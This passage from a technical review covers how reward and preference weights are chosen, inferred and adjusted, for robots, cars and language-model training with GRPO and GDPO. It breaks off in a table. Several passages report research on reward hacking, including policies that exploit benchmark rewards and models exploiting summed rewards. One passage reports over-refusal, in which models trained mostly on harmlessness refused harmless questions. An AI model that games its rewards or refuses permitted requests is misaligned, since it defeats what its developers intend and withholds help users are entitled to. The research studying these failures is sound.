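The same reasoning would help the robot from the corridor with soft obstacles, where a weight on speed and a weight on force produced identical behaviour. The posterior would include both weights and the mixtures between them. In the building with harder obstacles, a planner that prepared for the worst of these weightings would slow down to 1 metre per second, which is the right speed if people care about force. If they care about speed instead, slowing down would raise the cost from 16 to 20.

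The method also worked with raw observations, although nobody had defined lava. Examples of three terrains leave the value of many combinations of the 50 numbers undetermined. Lava's pattern differs from all three, so the plausible weights give it different values, and the risk-averse planner avoids it. Every method did much worse with the classifier, in large part because the classifier may label a lava cell as the target before the planner evaluates it.

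However, counting contacts with lava favours caution. A robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly, so the experiments give little evidence of how much useful work is lost by using the method.

### Separate weights for each environment

Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in all their training environments, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets them choose separate weights p₁, p₂ and so on for each environment, then combines the evidence:

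P(w given p₁, …, p_N) is proportional to P(w) · P(p₁ given w) · … · P(p_N given w)

Each factor comes from the formula for a single environment. Two user studies compared setting weights separately for each environment with the usual process. In the first, 30 people set weights for a grid world, and in the second, 60 people set them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. On average, the separate method took 51.4 percent less time, received 84.6 percent higher ratings for ease of use, and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments.

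The lower regret could have come from the inference rather than from the separate weights. To check, the researchers applied the same inference to the weights that people had chosen for all environments together. This helped, but the separate weights still did better.

In further experiments in the grid world, which had five terrain types, the division had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of them. With only two types, setting the weights was easy either way, and with all five, each environment was nearly as hard as the whole problem. People took longer to set weights for environments where few sets of weights gave the desired route, but these environments led to lower regret because they ruled out more wrong weights.

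Participants saw the desired route and only had to find weights that produced it, whereas real designers also have to decide what they want. The method also plans with the average of the posterior, so it offers no protection against a terrain that is missing from every environment.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

A feature can be present in training and still have no influence on the best behaviour. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of Alice, who is setting up a program to buy flights. She dislikes layovers and overnight flights. After she adds a penalty for layovers, the program picks the best flight in training, a nonstop for 7 dollars, so she adds no other penalties. Later it buys her a cheap overnight flight, because overnight flights have no penalty.

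The remedy is to ask Alice to choose between two reward functions that are both wrong. For instance, if both ignore layovers, one might lead to a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other to an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither is the best flight, but if she prefers the second, the program learns that she will pay extra to avoid flying overnight. The program selects the questions it expects to be most informative, as in the nurse's comparisons of speed and force, and updates the posterior after each answer. The normalising term is also much easier to compute, because it covers only the few reward functions in the question.

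Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers in a flight-shopping task and a grid world, each with 20 features. After as few as five small questions, regret in new environments was lower than with ordinary inverse reward design, even when the program chose the questions at random. Regret was lower still when the program chose questions for how informative they would be. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that no question can reveal the weight of a feature absent from the training environment.

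*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by continuing the questions after deployment. The program groups the environments the robot encounters into batches and asks the same question about every environment in a batch. Until the questions are answered, a risk-averse planner keeps the robot away from uncertain rewards.

In one experiment, each batch introduced new features. The program reached the best possible performance after about 40 updates to the posterior, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. While the program was still very uncertain, the risk-averse planner roughly halved the variance of the robot's reward. A simulation generated the answers from the true weights, and a person would have to answer separately for each environment in the batch. Liampas tried one answer per batch, but the program never converged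 on a reward function.

### Why one environment is not enough

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights ambiguous. The proof concerns two environments with the same features and true weights. If the second allows behaviours to differ in a way the first does not, some wrong weights agree with all possible feedback from the first environment but contradict feedback from the second.

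The proof constructs such weights by taking a direction u along which no two behaviours in the first environment differ, and adding a large enough multiple of u to the true weights. In an environment without lava, u can be the lava weight alone. In the corridor with soft obstacles, raising the weight on speed by 2 while lowering the weight on force by 1 leaves every total unchanged, because each newton of force always comes with half a metre per second of speed.

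Larian and colleagues then present an algorithm that chooses what to teach. First it keeps picking the environment that adds the most new constraints on the weights, until the selected environments cover all the constraints available in training. Then it picks feedback within those environments in the same way, choosing from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With only five pieces of feedback in an example environment, demonstrations narrowed down the weights the most, because each one implies that the demonstrated actions are better than all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons were the most informative, because they can also rank behaviours that are both bad.

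In two sets of 50 small grid worlds, one set with lava, the algorithm achieved zero or nearly zero regret in the 10 held-out test worlds. The same total amount of feedback drawn at random from the training worlds led to higher regret. The algorithm needed between 4 and 12 worlds on average, depending on the task and the type of feedback. Random selection used only slightly more, so the choice of worlds and feedback mattered more than the number of worlds.

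The teacher in these experiments knew the true weights and never made a mistake. The results therefore show how little feedback can be enough, but a designer who is still working out what she wants can't run this algorithm. The test worlds also came from the same distribution as the training worlds, and lava had its own features from the start.

### What the inference depends on

The program can be uncertain only about things it can represent. Liampas's new features, for example, were already in the program's list, with a value of zero until they appeared. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot's only information about terrain were colour values, a linear reward probably couldn't express what the designer wants. The delivery robot that wakes patients by driving through a ward has a similar problem if none of its sensor readings distinguish the ward from a corridor. All plausible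 weights then give the two the same score, so the robot has no basis for caution. Raw observations help because they may contain differences that nobody thought to list as features.

These methods also infer only the weights, so they can't correct a planner whose model of the environment is out of date.

The prior matters most for features that are absent from training, because nothing in the data can correct it. If the robot had assigned zero probability to every lava penalty above 1, it would have taken the shortcut. A prior can also lead a program to assign high probability to the wrong answer. Mindermann and colleagues tested a program limited to linear rewards when the true reward included interactions between features. The program ended up with almost no uncertainty about the reward but still had high regret in new environments. Including a broader set of possible rewards solved this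 problem but required more computation.

The model of the designer is another weak point. In the example, the designer had two proxies to choose from, one for each route. If nine out of ten available proxies had led to the detour, her choice would have been much weaker evidence, and the posterior for the three grass penalties would have been 23, 37 and 40 percent. The program therefore needs to know which alternatives she considered and where she tested them. Researchers often don't record such details. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

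Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that a designer's errors are independent, so a repeated mistake can badly mislead the program. Suppose the true grass penalty is 3, but the designer wrongly sends the robot over the grass in five environments like the one in the example. Each choice multiplies the odds of a penalty of 1 rather than 3 by about 7.4, and all five together multiply them by about 22,000. A lower β would weaken this effect, but the program would also learn less from good choices.

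The designer may also be a language model. If a system keeps whichever of the model's reward functions leads to the highest benchmark score, the weights it keeps are evidence of what the benchmark rewards, which may differ from what people want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the two human raters found all nine unnatural. Inverse reward design would treat such behaviour as evidence of what the designer intended.

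*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents an alternative that doesn't require a model of the designer. It trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This requires an assumption about how strong the correlation is, instead of assumptions about how designers choose.

Even if these assumptions hold, caution about everything new can stop a robot from doing anything useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. In Liampas's experiments, the risk-averse robots tended to stay near their starting point while they were uncertain. Liampas warns that a planner with a very large penalty on variance might even choose an action known to be harmful over a good one with an uncertain reward. A smaller penalty gave the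 best balance in those experiments, but it offers less protection.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem. In the lava example, a cautious robot always takes the detour, at a cost of 10. If it could first ask for the true lava penalty, it would take the shortcut whenever the penalty was −10 or 0, and its average cost would be −2. Asking therefore lowers the average cost by 12, so it is worthwhile unless the delay adds more than that.

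The program can also query the designer before deployment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have it search a large collection of environments for those that would reveal the most about the true weights. These tend to be environments where the current weights fail. The designer then revises the weights and can add missing features. In a simplified driving task, this improved a car's behaviour in new environments faster than the comparison methods did. He and Dragan caution that the approach works best if the collection covers everything the car will meet, because drastically different conditions can still cause unanticipated failures.

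## Changing the weights while the system is in use

Engineers can let the weights change while the system is in use. If the designer revises them before deployment, as He and Dragan propose, the system still uses the same weights in every condition it meets. The robot that chooses its speed could instead use a weight of 0.5 on an ordinary floor and 4 on a slippery one, which would give it the lowest possible cost on both.

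One way to change the weights during use is to keep a small catalogue of weight sets or finished policies and switch among them. Another is to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so that a person or a program can adjust them. A planner needs no special training for either method, because it works out its actions afresh and can use a new weight immediately. A neural network trained with one fixed set of trade-off weights needs more training to change the trade-off.

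A small catalogue can still be useful. On a floor with k = 0.2, the best weight is 2, which gives the lowest possible cost of 2.38. A robot that can choose only between weights of 0.5 and 4 has a cost of 2.5 if it chooses 4 and a cost of 3 if it chooses 0.5, so most of the benefit depends on choosing the better weight.

### Training a policy that takes the weights as an input

Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a policy for a simulated mining cart that collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The weights stand for the prices of the ores and the fuel, and they change while the cart is learning. The cart's neural network receives an image of the mine and the current weights. For each action, it estimates a vector Q of future totals, one per objective, and the cart usually takes the action with the highest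 weighted sum. Training repeats these steps:

1. The cart acts under the current weights w, and the program stores each state, action, reward vector r and next state s′.
2. The program draws some of these stored experiences from memory.
3. For each one, it calculates a target, r + γ·Q(s′, a*, w), where a* is the next action with the highest weighted sum under w.
4. It calculates another target in the same way, using weights picked at random from those the cart has met before.
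5. It adjusts the network to reduce the average error on both targets.

The network can learn different things from the same experience under different weights. Suppose it predicts that the cart will gain 5 units of ore and use 3 units of fuel if it keeps mining, or gain 3 units of ore and use 1 unit of fuel if it goes home. With weights of 0.8 on ore and 0.2 on fuel, mining scores 3.4 and going home scores 2.2. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, mining scores −0.6 and going home scores 0.2. Training with old weights also keeps the network from forgetting how to act when those weights return.

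The memory can become one-sided, because a cart that has been seeking one ore for a long time stores little experience of the other. Abels and colleagues therefore kept a second memory of whole episodes with varied results, and measured variety by the crowding distance used in NSGA-II.

They compared this network with a method that built up a catalogue of policies during training. Whenever the weights changed, the catalogue method copied the stored policy that looked best for the new weights and trained the copy further. A third method trained one network on the current weights alone. The table gives the average regret per episode, with every method using the second memory.

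| Method | Abrupt changes every 50,000 steps: whole run | Abrupt changes: last 250,000 steps | Continual gradual changes: whole run | Gradual changes: last 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights only | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.430 | 0.319 |
| Growing catalogue | 0.191 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| Weights as an input | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.219 | 0.064 |

The catalogue of policies eventually performed as well as the weight-conditioned network when there were long pauses between weight changes, but it failed when the weights changed continually, because no policy trained for long enough under any one set of weights. The estimates of each policy's value were therefore inaccurate, and old policies with overestimated values stayed in the catalogue. The problem comes from building the catalogue during use, so a catalogue finished beforehand would avoid it.

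Newer methods usually draw the weights at random during training, so the policy is trained on the whole range. Kubo and colleagues do this with their smooth version of the Chebyshev rule. Their policy learns from a weighted sum whose effective weights shift towards whichever objective is furthest behind. For example, if two objectives each have a preference of 0.5 and an ideal value of 10, and their current results are 8 and 4, a smoothing parameter of 1 makes the second temporarily count 7.4 times as much as the first. On eight simulated tasks with continuous actions, a simplified version of the method that also learned a model of the environment had an average hypervolume rank of 1.25, against 1.75 for its counterpart with linear weights.

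Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy in three stages, following the approach used for large language models. Their data set has 1.8 million demonstrations from six simulated robot tasks. The policy trains first on varied demonstrations of mixed quality, then on those from the two best Pareto fronts in the data, and finally for 1,000 steps on a small amount of new data. To test unfamiliar preferences, they held back 30 percent of the data. Even without the final stage, the policy had a higher hypervolume in the held-back regions than a new policy trained on them for 1,000 steps. The final stage improved the hypervolume further in five of the six tasks.

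Yang and colleagues also trained a policy on five tasks and adapted it to the sixth, where it did better than a new policy with the same amount of training. They acknowledge that its advantage may come from general practice at movement rather than anything it learned about trade-offs. Adapting the policy also required demonstrations from the new task, which engineers don't have when conditions change without warning.

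### What a dial can do on a real robot

Changing the preference weights also works outside simulation. *PROMO* (2026) describes a single policy, trained in simulation, that controls a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. Changing only the weights changed how closely the robot followed commands, how stable it was and how efficiently it moved. In some trials, the robot received the same recorded commands under every set of weights, so the differences in those trials did not come from the commands.

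*PCHC* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that learned to get up after a fall, with one weight on energy efficiency and another on resistance to pushes. The trade-off between the two matters more when conditions change. With all the weight on efficiency, the robot rose with little effort but quickly lost its balance when disturbed. Moving all the weight to resistance let it withstand the same disturbances, but its joints worked harder. An operator who expects pushes can therefore increase the weight on resistance without retraining the robot.

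*AMOR* (2025) uses adjustable weights to deal with the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers train one policy for a range of weights, then choose the final weights based on how the physical robot behaves, including during demanding motions. This is much faster than training a new policy for each set of weights they try.

Every behaviour the engineers can select by changing the weights still comes from the simulator. If the battery voltage drops and the motors deliver less torque, the engineers can look for the weights that work best, but perhaps none will work well. Teoh and colleagues' generalists performed worse than specialists even when compared across every setting of the weights.

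### Twenty-six weight sets for a racetrack

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) built a catalogue for a simulated Volkswagen T7 that follows a racing line. The car's controller has seven parameters. Five are weights on position error, heading error, speed error, jerk, and how fast the steering turns. The other two are penalties for breaking the controller's constraints.

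Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation searched for good values of all seven. It scored each candidate on two measures, the largest sideways deviation from the racing line and the typical error in speed. A separate surrogate model predicted each measure, and a third predicted whether a candidate would be feasible, meaning the car would respect its acceleration limits and stay close enough to the line. The acquisition rule multiplied the expected gain in hypervolume by the estimated feasibility, so the search favoured promising candidates that were unlikely to fail.

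Straights and curves need different weights, so Zarrouki and colleagues split the training tracks into these two types of segment and ran a separate search for each. A candidate that was infeasible on either type was excluded from both. After 50 random candidates and 400 rounds of optimisation, the Pareto fronts contained many near-duplicates. The program kept the best candidate on each measure, grouped the others by their results and kept one from each group. The final catalogue had 26 weight sets: 11 for straights, 11 for curves and 4 compromises.

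A neural network then learned which set of weights to use. Every 1.6 seconds, it picks one based on the car's speed, its recent errors, and the speeds and turns planned for the next 3 seconds. Its training reward is highest when both errors are zero. Rewarding only small sideways errors would have been a mistake, because the car could earn that reward by staying parked.

On Monteblanco, one of the two training tracks, the trained selector achieved a better combination of sideways and speed errors than any single weight set in the catalogue. It used the sets for straights on long straights, then moved through the compromise sets to the sets for curves as the road bent. Switching can beat the whole Pareto front because the front shows only the best results a fixed set can achieve.

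Zarrouki and colleagues then tested the selector on the Las Vegas Motor Speedway, a track used in neither the search nor the selector's training. The selector again did better than the fixed sets. A selector trained only on the Las Vegas track did slightly better than the original. Further training of the original selector on that track slightly reduced the sideways error but slightly increased the speed error. The original selector's result is good evidence that it can handle a new sequence of curves and straights, though only in simulation.

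### Whether an untrained selector is safe

Zarrouki and colleagues claim that even an untrained selector guarantees safe performance. They argue that every set of weights in the catalogue is safe by itself, so the selector can't make a dangerous choice. On the Monteblanco track, an untrained selector did about as well as a human expert's fixed weights.

The catalogue helps because a selector that could choose any numbers might pick weights that make the car uncontrollable, and the search has removed the candidates that failed. But the remaining sets passed their tests on the training tracks, and the reported results for the untrained selector come from one of those tracks. The untrained selector also used only some of the 26 sets because of its random initial parameters.

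The speed-picking robot shows how such a guarantee can stop holding. Suppose engineers build a catalogue with weights of 0.5 and 1 for floors where k is between 0.05 and 0.1. On those floors, even a random choice between the two is at most about 0.11 worse than the best possible weight. On the slippery floor with k = 0.4, the better of the two is 0.78 worse than the best possible weight, and the other is 2 worse. Even a perfect selector couldn't close this gap, because the best weight for that floor isn't in the catalogue.

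Switching adds another risk, because settings that are safe alone can be unsafe when alternated. For example, a car might have a sideways error and a heading error. At each step, setting A removes the existing heading error but turns a sideways error of x into a heading error of 2x. Setting B does the same with the two errors swapped. Either setting, used alone, removes both errors within two steps. If the car alternates between them, starting with A, a sideways error of 1 becomes a heading error of 2, then a sideways error of 4, and keeps doubling.

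Keeping each setting for at least two steps would solve the problem in this example. The racing controller recalculates its plan about 80 times between switches, which makes this kind of instability less likely but doesn't rule it out. Testing each set of weights separately can't reveal it, so engineers also need to test sequences of switches.

Zarrouki and colleagues note that changing the parameters of the controller's prediction model also requires new weights, as Gros and Zanon's theorem would suggest. Improving the model may therefore mean rebuilding the catalogue of weights.

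### What picks the weights in new conditions

A selector has to identify the current conditions before it can choose weights. Teoh and colleagues found good weights for their hopper by trial on each test floor, but a robot in use has to infer them from its sensor readings.

Le and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Optimal Weight Adaptation of Model Predictive Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, adjust the weights of an automated car as it meets a human driver at a crossing without traffic lights. The two waste time if both are cautious and may collide if both are aggressive. The car therefore estimates the weights that best explain the human's last 20 movements, about 4 seconds of driving, and sets its own weights accordingly.

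The method relies on a map from human weights to the car's best weights, which Le and Malikopoulos prepared in advance. For each of 81 combinations of human weights, they used Bayesian optimisation to search for the car's best weights, running 100 simulated crossings per candidate. Each candidate's score combined time, energy and a very large penalty for coming within 10 metres of the other vehicle. They then used a statistical model to estimate the car's best weights for human weights between the 81 combinations.

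The car kept its distance in 4,983 of 5,000 new simulations, compared with 4,981 for an earlier hand-designed rule. Where both methods were safe, the new one used less time and energy in 79 percent of cases, and the average improvement was about 21 percent. But the simulated humans chose their actions by minimising the type of objective that the car's estimator assumes. The estimator would still return a set of weights for a driver who doesn't behave this way, such as one looking at a phone. Le and Malikopoulos leave a safety guarantee to future work.

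If the simulator lacks a mechanism, adapting the weight can be worse than leaving it fixed. Suppose the speed-picking robot counts its failures each day, divides the average per crossing by v² to estimate k, and sets its weight to 10 times the result. On the slippery floor, the robot drives at v = 1 and has 0.4 failures per crossing, so it correctly raises the weight to 4.

On the floor where people bump into the robot when it drives slowly, the robot has 0.75 failures per crossing at the same speed. It attributes these failures to a very slippery floor and raises the weight to 7.5. It then drives more slowly, so more people bump into it and failures rise to 1.73 per crossing. The next update raises the weight to about 105. The cost per crossing rises from 8.5 to 19.8 and then 47.6, whereas a fixed weight of 0.5 would have kept it at 8.5.

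A person might notice that the robot is slowing down unnecessarily, but people need time and evidence. Suppose a change of floor wax raises a robot's falls from 1 to 8 per 10,000 crossings. At 100 crossings a day, the first fall after the change comes after 12.5 days on average. With a fast car, the problem is reaction time. At its top speed of 37.5 metres per second, the simulated Volkswagen travels 60 metres between two choices by its selector. An operator can set the selector's weights before a race in the rain, but probably can't correct them during a skid.

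### Fallback settings and limits on how fast weights may move

One precaution is to limit how much a weight can change at once. If the speed-picking robot may at most double or halve its weight each day, its cost per crossing on the slippery floor is 5 on the first day, then 3.78, 3.17 and 3 on the next three days. Without the limit, the cost would fall to 3 on the second day, so the limit slows a correct adjustment and adds to the total cost.

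It also makes a wrong adjustment less harmful. On the floor with people, the weight rises to 1 and then 2, and the cost on the third day is 12.9 instead of 47.6. Meanwhile, failures rise from 0.75 to 0.91 and then 1.13 per crossing, although the robot's model predicted that driving more slowly would reduce them. A program can use this contradiction as a signal to stop adapting and switch to a fallback, a setting chosen in advance for situations the selector can't handle. An upper limit on the weight would also help if the signal came late.

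The most cautious setting isn't always the best fallback, because driving slowly causes more failures on the floor with people. Stopping and calling for help may suit a delivery robot in an empty corridor, but not a car in fast traffic or a humanoid robot mid-step. Engineers therefore need to test both the fallback and the switch to it in the conditions where the other settings fail.

### When people's preferences change

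A selector that watches only the floor won't notice if the robot's owners come to regard failures as worse, so someone has to tell it. Weight-conditioned policies suit this kind of change, as with the prices of ore, because the world stays as it was during training. (Some methods for training language models move the weights as well, but during training rather than in use.)

But another part of the system may have adapted to the old preferences. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, show how this can happen to a model of the world. They study simple models, such as linear ones, which doctors can inspect but which can't be accurate about everything. Ordinary training makes the predictions as accurate as possible overall. Decision-focused training instead selects the model that leads to the best decisions under the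 current reward, so the model can be badly wrong about anything not included in that reward.

In one of their examples, an agent moves 1.5 units at a time in one direction and 5 units at a time in another, but its model must use the same step length for both. The reward during learning depends only on the first direction, so decision-focused training settles on a step of about 1.5. Later the second direction starts to matter, with a large penalty beyond 13 units. At position 10 in that direction, the model predicts that another step will lead to 11.5, but the real step leads to 15, which is past the limit. Planning again with the new preference doesn't help, because the plan relies on the same wrong step length.

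Often many models lead to equally good decisions under the current reward, and some of them transfer to other preferences much better than others. Sharma and colleagues therefore look for the model θ that maximises

average over w of J_w(θ), subject to J_w̄(θ) ≥ δ

Here J_w(θ) is the real return, under preference w, of the policy planned with model θ. The average covers the preferences people may have later, w̄ is the current preference, and δ is the lowest acceptable return under it.

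They tested this in a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, where the objectives are to shrink the tumour and lower the concentration of the drug. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, policies from the robust model reduced the tumour's diameter by about 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate many doses, both models' policies reduced it by about 50 percent.

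The robust model predicted the drug concentration inaccurately, with a typical error of 1.70, compared with 0.14 for a model trained for accuracy and 3.94 for the ordinary decision-focused model. It overestimated the concentration late in treatment, so its policies held back doses when side effects mattered more. Like a tuning weight, this error helps under the conditions that produced it, but it could mislead a doctor who takes the model as a description of the disease.

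Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the records of 5,939 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure. The decision-focused model did much worse when the preference moved away from the one used in training, and the robust model held up better. They estimated these results from past treatment decisions and did not try the policies on patients. The robust method requires the range of future preferences, but not how likely each one is. It also assumes that the disease behaves as before, so a hospital could use it to prepare for patients who want gentler treatment, but not for patients who respond differently to the drug.

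## Weighting several rewards when training language models

Developers also train language models on several rewards at once, usually by reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. Several scorers rate each response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some scorers are programs that check an answer or count words. Others are reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which responses people would prefer. Reward models typically rate qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

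The usual way to combine the ratings is a weighted sum. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write Python programs with seven rewards:

| The program or response… | Weight |
|---|---|
| follows the required format | 0.05 |
| has valid syntax | 0.05 |
| compiles | 0.05 |
| runs without errors | 0.25 |
| passes every test | 0.60 |
| resembles the structure of a reference solution | up to 0.30 |
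| passes every test and runs faster than the reference | up to 0.20 |

Most of these are tuning weights. Nobody wants a program that compiles but gives wrong answers, but rewarding it gives a model that can't yet pass the tests something to learn from. The weights also ensure that a wrong program never outscores a right one, since a program that fails any test earns at most 0.70 and one that passes them all earns at least 0.95.

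### Prompts and reward models as sampled conditions

Like the random pushes applied to the walking robot, the training prompts are a finite sample, and users will ask things that the sample doesn't include. The reward models add a second source of error because they stand in for people and may judge some responses differently than people would.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that models trained with most of the weight on harmlessness refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised them. More prompts would not have exposed the problem as long as the first model did all the scoring.

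Evaluations can have the same problem. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the same language model scores creative writing during training and in the final evaluation. A higher score could therefore reflect better writing or a closer fit to that model's scoring biases.

### How GRPO rescales the total

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO then gives each response an advantage, which measures how its reward r compares with the rest of the group:

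A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. With several rewards, the common practice is to add them and then normalise the total.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, points out that this discards information. Suppose two rewards are each 0 or 1, and the model writes two responses per prompt. On one prompt the totals are 0 and 1, so the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. On another prompt the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. The model therefore learns no more from a response that satisfied both rewards than from one that satisfied only one.

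The ranking within each group is still correct. What changes is how much one prompt counts compared with another, because GRPO in effect multiplies all the weights by the same factor for each prompt. On some prompts this cancels a weight completely. If every response to a hard maths problem is wrong, the responses differ only in the length reward. Multiplying that reward by 0.25 or by 1 then gives the same advantages, so the model learns to be brief at full strength either way. (Training set-ups that skip prompts on which all responses are equally correct avoid this.)

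*Two is better than one* (2026) notes that adding the rewards first also lets the one that varies most dominate the total. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1, so with equal weights correctness could change the total by six times as much.

### GDPO and its side effect

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalises each reward within the group before adding them up:

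A = w₁(r₁ − mean₁)/std₁ + w₂(r₂ − mean₂)/std₂ + …

A response that beats the other on one reward gets an advantage of 0.71, and one that beats it on both gets 1.41. A further normalisation over the whole batch of prompts then keeps the advantages in a steady range.

Under GDPO, the effective weight of a reward is w divided by the reward's standard deviation, which differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose the model writes 16 responses, 8 of them correct, and all have the right format except one of the correct ones. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for format. With equal weights, the correct response in the wrong format gets 1 − 3.87 = −2.87, while a wrong answer in the right format gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. Under GRPO the two would have tied, because each has a total reward of 1. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows more generally that responses with equal weighted totals need not get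 equal advantages under this kind of normalisation. A GDPO weight is therefore not a fixed exchange rate between objectives, so a developer can't read it as a preference weight.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, address this by reducing the weight of a reward that the model already earns most of the time. They multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's average over the batch as a share of its range, and γ controls how strongly the weight is reduced. If γ = 1 and the whole batch resembles the group of 16, the correctness weight is multiplied by 0.5 and the format weight by 0.06. The correct response in the wrong format then scores 0.26, and the wrong answer scores −0.48.

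In maths experiments, this improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 percent on a set of competition problems. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the differences. Wang and colleagues also note that the rule does not stop a discounted objective from getting worse.

### Measured results for GDPO

Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response within the limit earned another. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult school maths competition, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

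| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Both methods made responses far shorter but lost some accuracy, and GDPO lost less of it. Across five sets of test problems and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and equal in 1.

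In a second task, models learned to call external software tools. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7 percent of responses correctly with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. The model never learned the format with a simpler remedy, GRPO without division by the standard deviation, even though this version distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2.

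Other researchers found smaller gains. Hu and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, trained models of four sizes on programming problems. GRPO and GDPO had nearly the same average scores across four test sets at the three smaller sizes. At the largest size, GRPO averaged 47.3 percent and GDPO 48.9 percent. The rival method averaged 51.5 percent at that size. It changes only the number that the weighted total is divided by, so that a reward with a large scale doesn't dominate the normalisation. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed.

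### Why lowering a weight may do nothing

Liu and colleagues also tried giving length less priority when training the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, not always in the expected direction, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

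They attribute this to brevity being much easier to learn than correctness. Both algorithms reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. A developer who treated the weights as exchange rates would have expected halving one of them to cause a large change.

Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct than by changing the reward's weight. With GDPO, this condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above its level before training, and raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, but overlong responses rose to 29.2 percent. With the condition in place, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong responses, as expected. Verma also recommends making rewards conditional on correctness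 when a model exploits a sum of several rewards.

### Letting the weights move during training

If some objectives are easier to learn than others, a fixed weight may spend effort on an objective the model has already mastered. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust the weights at every training step instead. Their gradient-based method first calculates the gradient g of each objective, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to improve it. It then updates each weight:

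wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(η·Iᵢ/μ), where Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + …)

The constants η and μ control how fast the weights change, and a final division makes them sum to 1. An objective gains weight if improving it also improves the others, or if its gradient is large, which suggests the model still has much to learn about it.

In an example with a two-parameter model, accuracy and conciseness each start with a weight of 0.5. The gradient is (2, 1) for accuracy and (1, −1) for conciseness, so their sum is (3, 0), and I is 6 for accuracy and 3 for conciseness. With η/μ = 0.1, the weights become 0.57 for accuracy and 0.43 for conciseness. Later, the model is nearly always concise, and the conciseness gradient shrinks to (0.1, −0.1). If the accuracy gradient is unchanged, the next update moves the weights to 0.69 for accuracy and 0.31 for conciseness.

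The weights thus depend on what the model can still learn, not on anyone's preferences. In the experiments, which also included clarity as an objective, the weight on conciseness quickly fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and compared the method with three fixed sets of weights. These results are for GRPO, averaged over the checkpoints on each run's Pareto front:

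| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | Accuracy | Response length (tokens) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
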